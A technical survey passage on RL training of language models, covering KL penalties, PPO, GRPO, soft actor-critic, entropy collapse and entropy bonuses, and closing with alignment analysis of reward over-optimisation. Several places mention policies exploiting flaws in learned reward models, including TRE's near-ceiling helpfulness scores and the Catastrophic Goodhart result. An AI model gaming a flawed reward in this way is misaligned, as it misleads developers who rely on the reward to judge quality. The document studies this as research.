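PPO subtracts β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) from the reward at every token. The sum of these adjusted rewards over a response, averaged over responses, equals the maximum-entropy objective J(π) defined earlier.

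One complication is that this reward depends on the policy, whereas a policy gradient treats rewards as fixed. Differentiating J gives

∇J = E[Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)] − β E[Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

where Gₜ is the return from token t onwards, KL charges included. The second term comes from the change in the charges themselves. It is zero, because the probabilities in each state always add up to 1, so ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own tokens. PPO can therefore treat the charge as an ordinary reward.

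PPO's critic then learns the soft value of each state under the current policy, and the one-step advantage of a token is

r − β log(π/π_ref) + V(s′) − V(s).

By the consistency equation, this advantage is zero for every token once the policy is optimal. In the two-token example at β = 0.5, starting with A has an advantage of 0 − 0.055 + 0.717 − 0.662 = 0. PPO's updates therefore vanish at the same policy that soft actor-critic targets, although clipping and an imperfect critic make PPO's updates toward it approximate.

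GRPO moves the penalty from the reward to the loss because, as *ARMOR* (2026) explains, a penalty in the reward also penalises length. If the log-ratio averages 0.05 per token and β is 0.001, the penalty on a 10,000-token response is 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer.

### What soft actor-critic would change

The table compares the three methods, with soft actor-critic in the form described earlier for text.

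| | GRPO | PPO | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Fresh responses, several per prompt | Fresh responses | Replay buffer of old and new responses |
| What the critic estimates | No critic | Value of each partial response | Q-value of every possible next token |
| Policy update | Same push on every token of a response | Push on each sampled token, by its advantage | Moves all token probabilities towards exp((Q − V)/β) |
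| Networks in memory | 2: policy, reference | 3: policy, critic, reference | 6: policy, two critics, their two copies, reference |
| Memory at 7 billion parameters | 126 GB | 238 GB | 378 GB |

The last row assumes that every network is the same size, with 16 bytes per parameter for a network in training (its weights, gradients and optimizer state) and 2 bytes for one that isn't. It leaves out any reward model and the memory for processing text. Under these assumptions, dropping PPO's critic saves 47% of the memory, which agrees with the estimate of "close to half" in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training.

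### Has anyone tried it?

The June 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues sorts research on language models by the design choices of classical reinforcement learning, namely how to define the task, how to explore and how to learn. It finds much work on critic-free policy gradients that use the final reward, and little on value-based methods, bootstrapping or off-policy critics. The actor-critic methods it lists are PPO and seven refinements of PPO. It describes soft actor-critic's policy update and off-policy critics as unexplored for language models.

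One of the survey's explanations is that backpropagating through a large critic takes too much compute. This is a real problem for robots, whose actions are continuous. But when the actions are a finite list of tokens, the critic outputs a number for each token and the policy update treats those numbers as constants, so no gradient has to pass through the critic. ETPO worked this way with 32,016 tokens. The survey's other explanation, that existing versions for discrete actions assume far fewer actions than a vocabulary contains, is more convincing.

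The claim about off-policy critics was already out of date. *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, from December 2025, trains one with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Its critic writes text instead of outputting a number, and an action is a whole turn, such as a message to a customer or a call to a database. The same language model plays every role, with different prompts:

1. It takes an action and predicts, in a short summary, what will happen next and whether the task will succeed.
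2. A slowly changing copy of the model reads what actually happened next, predicts the rest, and combines the two into a new summary. Training moves the original prediction towards this one. This is bootstrapping in words.
3. The model turns its prediction into a critique of the action and rewrites the action accordingly.
4. Fine-tuning makes the rewritten action more likely.

None of these steps needs an importance weight, so the method can learn from old turns. One version used only fresh data, while another filled half of each batch from a replay buffer, so it needed half as many new responses. The table gives success rates in percent on hard maths problems, 20 Questions and simulated customer service for a shop.

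| Method | 7B, maths | 7B, 20 Questions | 7B, shop | 32B, maths | 32B, 20 Questions | 32B, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.3 | 17.2 | 31 | 73.4 | 24.0 | 52 |
| GRPO | 52.5 | 18.4 | 32 | 71.8 | 25.6 | 49 |
| Text critic, fresh data | 56.2 | 26.0 | 42 | 72.7 | 32.1 | 56 |
| Text critic, half replay | 53.2 | 26.4 | 39 | 71.9 | 30.8 | 58 |

Replay reduced accuracy only slightly. The method led clearly on the two conversational tasks with the smaller model, but with the larger model it led by only a few points on the shopping task. It had no consistent advantage in maths, where the whole solution counts as a single action and the critic can only predict the final reward.

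The improvement seems to come more from the advice in the critiques than from accurate values. On 100 new shop conversations, the text critic's predictions explained 33% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 41% for an ordinary numerical critic trained on the same data. When the 7-billion-parameter model imitated the best-rated of several sampled actions instead of revising one, its success rate in the shop fell from 42% to 29%. The training losses contain no entropy bonus or KL penalty towards a reference model, so the method is an off-policy actor-critic but not a maximum-entropy one. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well a numerical soft critic would work.

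| Method | What the critic values | Soft values | Bootstrapping | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-GLAM | One of about eight commands | Yes | Yes | 250 million |
| ETPO | Each token, in programs of up to 256 | Yes | Yes | 7 billion |
| DQO | Each partial response | Yes | Not in its best version | 7 billion |
| *Natural Language Actor-Critic* | A whole turn, in words | No | Yes | 32 billion |

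All four can learn from old data. Nobody seems to have published a test of the full combination (a bootstrapped soft critic for tokens, trained from a replay buffer) on responses thousands of tokens long, or on a model with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Are fresh responses cheap?

Yang and colleagues point out that a language model can restart from any prompt and write many responses in parallel, without a robot or any other outside system. A trainer can then average over many responses instead of learning a critic. This argument is good for maths problems but weaker for agents. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that makes eight attempts at each of 128 questions, with up to five searches per attempt. One batch can therefore take up to 5,120 searches, and ordinary training discards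 the batch after a single update.

The best evidence on when a critic is worth its cost comes from Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment, c, measures how closely its average update points in the direction of the true gradient. The noise scale, ν, measures how much single updates vary around that average. With B responses per update, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is about

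c / √(1 + ν/B).

A bootstrapped critic usually lowers the noise, but its errors lower the alignment. Suppose PPO has alignment c = 0.8 and noise scale ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 100 responses per update, PPO's cosine is 0.33 and GRPO's is 0.16. With 50,000, they are 0.80 and 0.96. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 5,700 responses because a larger batch averages away noise but not bias. Longer tasks raise this threshold. On one simulated robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for 5-step episodes to 4,032 for 200-step ones.

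The language models followed the same pattern, with PPO ahead when each update used fewer responses and GRPO catching up when it used more. On maths problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at 4 and 16 responses per update, while GRPO was level or ahead at 1,024 or more. On tasks in a computer terminal, with a 4-billion-parameter model, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 responses per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. One version of PPO with 128 responses matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18–29% less computation.

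The experiments favour the critic, which could see the reference answer or the hidden tests and had its own training before the comparison began. The terminal results also come from only one training run per setting. Even so, the study explains why critic-free methods suit laboratories that can run very large batches, and why this may change as tasks get longer. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours on the terminal tasks.

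These results are less encouraging for soft actor-critic than for PPO. In maths, GRPO overtook only the PPO version that bootstrapped most heavily, in which the final reward had almost no direct weight in an early token's advantage. Soft actor-critic's one-step targets bootstrap even more heavily. Wei and colleagues also trained all their critics on final rewards, so even the heavily bootstrapped version avoided the errors that build up when a critic learns from its own estimates.

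### Can a critic learn accurate values?

A critic also has to be accurate enough to justify the memory it uses, and critics trained with the standard recipe often aren't. The PPO critic that Chen and colleagues tested was hardly more accurate than the group average, as described earlier. With more bootstrapping (λ = 0.95), its error rose from 0.161 to 0.169, making it slightly worse than the average. Even on problems from its training data, the error fell only to 0.152. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls this problem value flattening. The critic can distinguish a promising response from a poor one, but misses the changes in value within a response.

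*S3AC* traces part of the difficulty to the start of training. The initial model writes few responses that are both long and correct, so the critic trains on few examples of them. The critic's new output layer also produces such large gradients that the usual limit on gradient size shrinks the updates to the rest of the network. The method therefore pretrains the critic on responses from models of varied ability, starts the output layer with small weights and raises the limit tenfold.

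With these changes, it beat a modern version of GRPO at every size tested. A 397-billion-parameter model averaged 87.3% with the critic and 85.1% without it, and a 35-billion-parameter model averaged 80.5% with it and 76.4% without. The comparison is cleaner for the larger model, because training the smaller one also involved using the critic to select problems. With only one response per problem, the smaller model reached 80.9% with the critic, while the better of two critic-free methods peaked at 70.4% and then declined.

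Other papers from 2026 also trace the problem to the training recipe. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) restricts the critic's outputs to the range of possible rewards, among other changes. With one response per prompt, it matches or beats a group-based method on models of up to 30 billion parameters. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) finds that the instability decreases when each policy update is small and has low variance. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the critic reason in writing before it gives a value. The benefit of token-level credit is less settled. *Li²SAO* (2026) finds that it helps in long sequences of tool calls but adds little in single-turn reasoning.

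The renewed use of critics hasn't brought training much closer to soft actor-critic. Qi and colleagues' method and S3AC both train the critic on the final reward, so neither has the one-step targets that let soft actor-critic reuse old responses.

### Does old data destabilise training?

Yang and colleagues warn on theoretical grounds that learning from old data, bootstrapping and using a neural network can each work alone, but together can make value estimates diverge, a problem known as the deadly triad. Soft actor-critic combines all three, and relies on a second critic and slowly changing copies of both critics to stay stable.

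Most replay experiments with language models avoid the problem by having no critic. Ma and colleagues stored complete attempts and picked those with large rewards or penalties more often. On all seven of their main tasks, this did worse than using only fresh data, because old attempts with extreme rewards kept dominating the batches. They then multiplied each attempt's priority by exp(−age/τ), which halves it about every 350 updates at the default τ = 500. The table gives the best success rate during training on five of the tasks, in percent.

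| Task and model size | KL penalty and entropy bonus | Fresh only | Replay | Replay with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered by search, 7B | On | 50.8 | 33.6 | 74.2 |
| AIME competition maths, 7B | Off | 20.5 | 16.8 | 24.2 |
| Frozen lake described in text, 0.5B | Off | 29.7 | 28.1 | 30.5 |
| Frozen lake shown in images, 3B | On | 27.0 | 25.0 | 63.0 |
| Geometry diagrams, 3B | On | 47.5 | 44.7 | 48.1 |

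On an easy version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where scores range from −1 to 3, the score rose from 0.49 with fresh data to 2.30 with replay. The replay runs made three updates for every one in the fresh-only runs, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. But plain replay failed despite the extra updates, so they were not enough alone. All the runs used the same random seed, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

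Ma and colleagues report that replay worked better with the KL penalty and entropy bonus switched off. They argue that old attempts are already far from the reference model, so the penalty outweighs the reward, and that the buffer supplies enough variety without a bonus. The evidence for this is thin because they tightened the limit on advantages at the same time and give no separate scores for each change. The second column of the table also shows that two of the largest gains came with both terms on.

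The finding may not apply to soft actor-critic. When soft actor-critic reuses a stored step, it recalculates the later KL penalties from the current policy's probabilities, whereas a policy-gradient method must use the tokens that the old policy chose.

The other replay methods also limit the age of the data. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) deletes responses after a fixed number of steps and adds the remaining ones to a full batch of fresh responses. This beat both GRPO and plain replay at three model sizes. *Buffer Matters* (2026) warns that mixing responses from many stages of training adds noise. Reusing old data therefore works, but so far mostly when the data is fairly recent. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* matches or beats GRPO with slightly old responses, but leaves off-policy value functions to future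 work.

### What leading open-weight models use

Critic-free training is still the norm. S3AC lists 2026 models from DeepSeek, Kimi, Xiaomi and the Intern team as examples. The KL penalty has become less common. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, removes it, and *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) leaves it out "following recent practice". One likely reason is that automatic checks are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy close to its starting point.

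KL terms survive in other forms. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as maths, coding and agent tasks with GRPO, then distilling them into one model. In the distillation stage, the model writes its own text and training reduces its KL divergence from the expert teachers. For a single teacher, minimising that divergence over a whole response means maximising

E[ Σₜ ( log π_teacher(aₜ|sₜ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

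which is a maximum-entropy objective with the teacher's log-probabilities as the reward. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek computes the divergence over the full vocabulary because estimates from sampled tokens were too noisy. The discrete version of soft actor-critic replaces samples with exact sums for the same reason.

The loss that *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) attributes to Kimi is also familiar. It is the square of

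(1/η) log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − R + b(x),

where π_t is the policy at the start of the current round, b(x) is a baseline for the prompt and 1/η plays the part of β. This is the whole-response consistency error used by DRO, except that the reference is replaced every round. If each round reached its optimum, the policy after T rounds would be proportional to π₀ exp(TηR), where π₀ is the original model. Ten rounds with β = 1 would therefore lead to the same policy as one round with β = 0.1, so the pull towards the original model fades as training continues.

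GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, is the main exception to critic-free training. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used to train it on agent tasks. A GRPO group can't be used until its slowest response is finished, and by then the others are out of date. With a critic, training needs only one response per prompt and can use it as soon as it is complete. The method updates the critic twice for every policy update and freezes the critic's attention layers to keep it stable.

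In tests with a 30-billion-parameter model, the method solved 29.8% of a set of real software problems, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same correction for old data. It led by about four points on each of four maths tests. Its critic learns from final rewards, as in S3AC, and its objective has no KL penalty. It limits drift by ignoring any token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated it.

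## Does rewarding randomness help a language model explore?

Trainers who drop the KL penalty also lose a term that keeps the policy's probabilities spread out. The obvious replacement is an entropy bonus with weight α, which they can add to PPO or GRPO without a replay buffer or a soft critic. As in robot control, the bonus is meant to keep the policy from settling too early on one way of acting.

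### Entropy collapse

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and programming problems whose answers could be checked automatically. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty. In every run, the entropy of the next-token distribution dropped steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero, which is called entropy collapse. Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy happened in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

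Learning stalls when entropy nears zero. If one token has nearly all the probability at every step, the model's responses to a prompt are almost identical and earn the same reward, so GRPO's advantages are zero. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's total entropy.

Cui and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the results:

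accuracy = b − a exp(H),

where H is the average entropy per token, and a and b depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a. From the first 36 training steps, the curve predicted the final accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models with an average error of 0.5 points on maths and 1.9 on programming. Cui and colleagues caution that the pattern isn't universal, since studies with other models or off-policy data found different ones. A good fit also doesn't show that low entropy causes the ceiling. A model that has learned all it can from its training problems will become more certain too.

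### Why entropy falls

For a small update, the change in entropy at a state is approximately

−Cov(log π(a|s), Δℓ(s, a)),

where Δℓ is the change in a token's logit and the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the update favours tokens that were already likely. In one simple form of policy gradient, Δℓ is proportional to the token's advantage.

In the earlier multiplication example, the tokens 42, 48 and 36 had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and advantages of +0.27, −0.53 and −0.53. The covariance is +0.23, so a step of size 0.1 lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.81. If the unlikely 36 were the correct token instead, the covariance would be −0.11 and the entropy would rise. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) later found that the formula correctly predicted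 whether entropy would rise or fall between successive checkpoints 95.5% of the time, excluding failed runs.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, attribute most of the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. A model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, so a positive advantage concentrates the probability further, while a negative one spreads it out. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B without one kind of token. The final entropy was 0.015 without negative-advantage tokens and 0.88 without positive-advantage tokens. Both versions were two to three points less accurate than ordinary GRPO, so discarding one kind of token is not a good solution.

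Clipping also affects entropy. It usually limits increases in a token's probability to 20%, which mainly holds back rare tokens. When Jin and colleagues raised this limit to 28%, entropy no longer collapsed. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also concludes that suitable clipping can prevent collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

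### What an entropy bonus rewards in text

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the maximum entropy at each step is log 150,000, or 11.9 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). The entropy reaches this maximum when every token is equally likely, which produces noise. At α = 0.001, a 1,000-token response of noise receives a bonus of 0.001 × 11.9 × 1,000 = 11.9, whereas a correct answer receives a task reward of 1. A 2,000-token response of noise receives 23.8. Sensible text also receives a larger bonus when it is longer. At an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token, each additional 1,000 tokens adds 0.3.

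Random tokens also damage the text, and the damage compounds with length. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the response, the proportion of responses still intact after n tokens is 0.999ⁿ, which is 97% at 32 tokens, 37% at 1,000 and 0.03% at 8,192.

The two calculations help explain why the bonus is so hard to tune. Spreading 0.1% of the probability evenly over the vocabulary adds only about 0.02 nats per step. Over 1,000 tokens, this earns a bonus of 0.02 but ruins 63% of the responses that would have been correct. A little noise therefore loses more reward than it gains in bonus, while complete noise earns far more than correct answers do. The policy can still move from a little noise to complete noise, because once a response can no longer be correct, further random tokens increase the bonus without reducing the reward. If the policy learns to produce random tokens after a mistake,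 making that mistake increases the total return.

The experiments below weaken this incentive by rewarding entropy only in the current state, the shortcut described earlier, and they usually average the entropy over tokens. The bonus still pushes probability towards unlikely tokens at every step.

Random choices do less harm in robot control than in text generation, because a slightly wrong movement is often easy to correct. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard simulated robots choose movements in three to six dimensions, for at most about 1,000 steps. In text, very few of the options are sensible. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B assigns a probability above one in a million to fewer than five of its 152,064 tokens on average. Five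 equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.6 nats, and the maximum for the full vocabulary is 11.9 nats. The policy can gain the other 10.3 nats only through tokens that currently have almost no probability.

A KL penalty doesn't create this pressure, because it favours spreading probability only where the reference model already does. Suppose the reference model gives one token a probability of 99.985% and each of 150,000 others a probability of one in a billion, and all of them lead to the same reward. With a KL penalty alone, the best policy keeps these probabilities, so the unlikely tokens total 0.015%. With an entropy bonus of equal weight (α = β), the formula given earlier replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the unlikely tokens' total to 83%. *SAGE* (2026) derives the same formula and concludes that the bonus smooths the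 whole distribution without directing exploration anywhere in particular.

### The plain bonus in experiments

Small changes in α have large effects. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO and a plain bonus. At α = 0.001, the bonus did little to slow the fall in entropy. At α = 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40. The distribution over the next token became nearly uniform, and the model wrote mostly meaningless text. Using the same base model, Jin and colleagues found that α = 0.001 reduced the collapse in entropy, while α = 0.002 made entropy climb continuously late in training.

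A fixed α can also stop working during a run. In one of Shen's experiments, entropy was stable at first but fluctuated wildly after about 200 steps, while accuracy stopped improving.

In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length directly by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with different maximum response lengths, using PPO without a KL penalty. On the MATH dataset, bonuses of 0.0001 and 0.001 helped when responses were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried hurt at 4,096 tokens or more. On Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, the same two bonuses helped at 32 tokens, but at 512 even 0.0001 did not help. A bonus of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points, to almost zero, at 512.

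This pattern fits the compounding-error calculation, but the milder losses must have come from training rather than from stray tokens in the test responses. In testing, Huang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 70%, which would have excluded a thin tail of bad ones. Sampling in training had no such limit, and one likely cause of the losses is that stray tokens made more of the training responses fail, including some with sound reasoning.

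### Three ways to restrict the bonus

All three studies also tested a more selective bonus. The table compares accuracy in percent, averaged over six maths tests for AEnt and five for SIREN. The symbol α is the weight of the plain bonus.

| Model and test | No bonus | Plain bonus | Selective bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, α = 0.002 | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 (AEnt) |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 (AEnt) |
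| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, α = 0.002 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 54.2 (AEnt) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, α = 0.001 | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 (SIREN) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH, α = 0.001 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 (TRE) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH, α = 0.001 | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 (TRE) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown, α = 0.001 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 (TRE) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown, α = 0.001 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 (TRE) |

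The plain bonus never changed accuracy by more than a point in either direction. The selective ones added between 0.8 and 2.9 points.

At each step, **AEnt** drops the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary, rescales the remaining probabilities and computes their entropy. It also adjusts α automatically, raising it when entropy falls below a lower limit and reducing it when entropy exceeds an upper one, while keeping α within a fixed range. Soft actor-critic instead steers entropy towards a single target. In the first row of the table, AEnt's α started at 0.002 and could vary between 0.0006 and 0.009.

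Shen motivates the reduced set with a toy problem that has 100,000 actions. A plain bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal but not when only 5 or 1 were, whereas a bonus on the reduced set still helped. But in the toy problem, the method dropped at least 98% of the actions. Dropping a third of a 150,000-token vocabulary lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats, so it's surprising that this helps at all. A fixed α gave similar accuracy, so the automatic adjustment doesn't explain the gain either. The adjustment did prevent a rise in entropy that had made responses longer and more repetitive. For each method, Shen reports the checkpoint with the best average test score, which probably makes all the AEnt rows look somewhat better than they should.

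**SIREN**, the method of Jiang and colleagues, restricts both the tokens and the positions. At each step, it measures entropy only over the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. It then applies the regularisation only at the positions in a response where this entropy is highest. These are often words such as "Then" or "Once", which set the direction of the next step. Finally, it replaces the bonus with a penalty on the squared distance from the starting entropy, H₀:

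−w (H − H₀)².

This term has the same gradient as an ordinary bonus with α = 2w(H₀ − H). Although w is fixed, the effective α shrinks as entropy rises toward its starting level and becomes negative above it. This works much like soft actor-critic's automatic tuning, but without a separate update for α.

This penalty was the most important part. Without it, average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 30.6%, even with a bonus of only 0.0001. SIREN's gains were larger when the model answered each problem several times and was graded on its most common answer. Accuracy was then 54.6%, compared with 48.7% without a bonus and 49.2% with a plain bonus. SIREN beat the best competing method by 6.6 points on each of two AIME exams, which is only two problems out of 30.

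**TRE** limits the bonus to plausible tokens. One version uses the two most likely tokens at each step. The other, shown in the table, uses the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. If a single token has at least 99%, there is no bonus at that step. α stays fixed at 0.001. Huang and colleagues scale the entropy so that its maximum is still log 150,000, but the policy can reach that maximum only by making the plausible tokens equally likely.

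The adaptive set was more stable than the fixed pair, which can push the model towards a second token even where only one is right. With the fixed pair, the average probability of the most likely token on Countdown fell to about 0.67 midway through training. Including even a small part of the tail in the adaptive set does harm. Raising the set's limit from 99% to 99.9% lowered Countdown accuracy from 67.0% to 65.7%.

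TRE's most striking result calls for more caution. With a learned reward model for helpfulness, TRE raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 3.24 to 3.88. The reward model's scores ranged only from −3.5 to 4.0, so an average this close to the top could mean that the policy was exploiting the reward model's flaws. Huang and colleagues treated the reward as the true objective and didn't check for this.

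None of the three studies compares its method with the other two, so there is no direct evidence on which restriction works best. The ablations suggest that a trainer needs both a narrow set of tokens and some way to stop entropy from rising too far.

### Why studies disagree

Jin and colleagues compared many ways of controlling entropy on the same model and data. The table gives some of their results, averaged over five maths tests. The last column is the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

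| Method | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Adjusted bonus, threshold 0.20 | 0.20 | 43.1 | 72.1 |
| Adjusted bonus, threshold 0.37 | 0.31 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| Higher clipping limit | 0.54 | 44.0 | 73.8 |

Average accuracy hardly depends on entropy. The model with almost no entropy left did as well as most of the others, though it solved the fewest problems in 64 attempts. Preserving entropy therefore seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve more than it improves accuracy on a single attempt. But making fewer updates per batch raised the figure in the last column by about three points without any bonus.

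The adjusted bonus comes from Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model. It applies only when entropy is below a threshold, and α rises or falls by a fixed amount at each step. In the table, a threshold of 0.20 lowered accuracy, while 0.37, the model's entropy before training, slightly raised it. When Hu and colleagues tested the method, it scored 2.9 points higher than GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but 0.8 points lower on Qwen2.5-7B.

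Cui and colleagues recommend acting on the covariance directly instead of adding a bonus. Their Clip-Cov method randomly selects a small number of high-covariance tokens and blocks their updates. Their KL-Cov method penalizes KL divergence from the pre-update policy on the tokens with the highest covariance. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

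Other groups have had less success with these methods. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, both were almost two points worse than GRPO. Yu and colleagues found Clip-Cov the most accurate of six methods on a 3-billion-parameter model, but on the 7-billion-parameter version its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Responses ran to the length limit without giving an answer, and when almost every response fails, there are few differences in reward to learn from. In contrast, *What Broke & Why* reports that Clip-Cov kept a search agent's entropy between 0.64 and 0.73 after several other attempts had failed.

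Some of this disagreement comes from differences in setup. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies KL-Cov's penalty to 0.02% of tokens, whereas Huang and colleagues apply it to 20%, a thousand times as many. Jiang and colleagues also used the higher clipping limit of 28% for their main model. This limit itself helps preserve entropy, which reduces the need for a bonus. Most of the studies used Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. *STARE* (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion. It adjusts the weights of selected tokens to hold entropy near a target and reports results 4–8% better than DAPO and other methods on two AIME exams.

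### Which randomness is worth keeping?

Yu and colleagues argue that total entropy is the wrong thing to measure, because it combines variety among correct responses with variety among incorrect ones. For a reward of 0 or 1, they show that the entropy of complete responses is exactly

H(reward) + p H(correct responses) + (1 − p) H(incorrect responses),

where p is the chance of a correct response. Suppose a model's correct responses have an entropy of 100 nats and its incorrect ones 150. If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, total entropy falls from about 126 to 105 nats. An entropy bonus would resist this change, even though the correct responses are as varied as before.

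In experiments comparing 12 trained models, every model had higher average entropy per token in its incorrect responses than in its correct ones. A bonus that treats all entropy alike may therefore mainly preserve randomness associated with incorrect responses. However, the models used a narrower range of strategies in their correct solutions after training, so training also removed some useful variety. The experiments used one random seed per method.

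Hu and colleagues try to keep variety between whole responses instead of between tokens. Their method, Info-GRPO, adds a random number from 1 to 10 to the prompt for half of the training responses. It gives a small entropy bonus on the ordinary prompts and penalises entropy on the numbered ones. They intend each number to lead to a different line of reasoning that the model then follows with confidence. On five maths tests, average accuracy rose from 45.0% with GRPO to 49.1% with Info-GRPO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and by about three points for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The gain was only 0.2 points for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

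## What does this kind of training do for alignment?

Alignment means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend, and a reward expresses their intentions only approximately. Maximum-entropy training could help in three ways. The KL penalty could limit how much a flawed reward changes the model, the trained policy could tolerate some errors in the reward, and token-level rewards could identify which parts of a response were good or bad.

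### The penalty as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward writes only the top-scoring response, or only those that tie for the top score. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model had explored every possible text.

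With the penalty, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(R/β). Korbak and colleagues point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence and the trained model as the posterior. Suppose the reference model insults the user in 10% of its responses, and the reward is −1 for an insult and 0 otherwise. The best policy insults the user in 6.3% of responses at β = 2, 1.5% at β = 0.5 and about five in a million at β = 0.1.

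On this view, training can fail either because the target is wrong or because the model doesn't reach it. Korbak and colleagues go further and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that it degrades a language model when there is no KL term, while methods that minimise a divergence from the target work well without one. The first claim has held up poorly, since many developers now train reasoning models without a KL penalty and still get usable text.

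Earlier experiments found, but did not explain, that the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. This follows from the Bayesian formula if the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Weighting the responses by exp(R/β) then raises the average reward by σ²/β, at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). For example, a divergence of 8 nats would raise the average by four standard deviations. This relationship compares the best policies for different values of β, not successive stages of one training run.

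A Bayesian update is only as reliable as its evidence, and the annotators who supply the comparisons often disagree. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

### When large errors defeat the penalty

In a 2023 study of over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues found that true quality started to fall if the KL divergence grew too large. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), they also found that an explicit KL penalty gave a higher learned reward than early stopping at the same divergence, but not a higher true reward. So in those experiments, the penalty was no better than early stopping at separating real quality from errors in the learned reward.

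Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail completely. They treat the learned reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. When it is, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, but no better true quality than that model.

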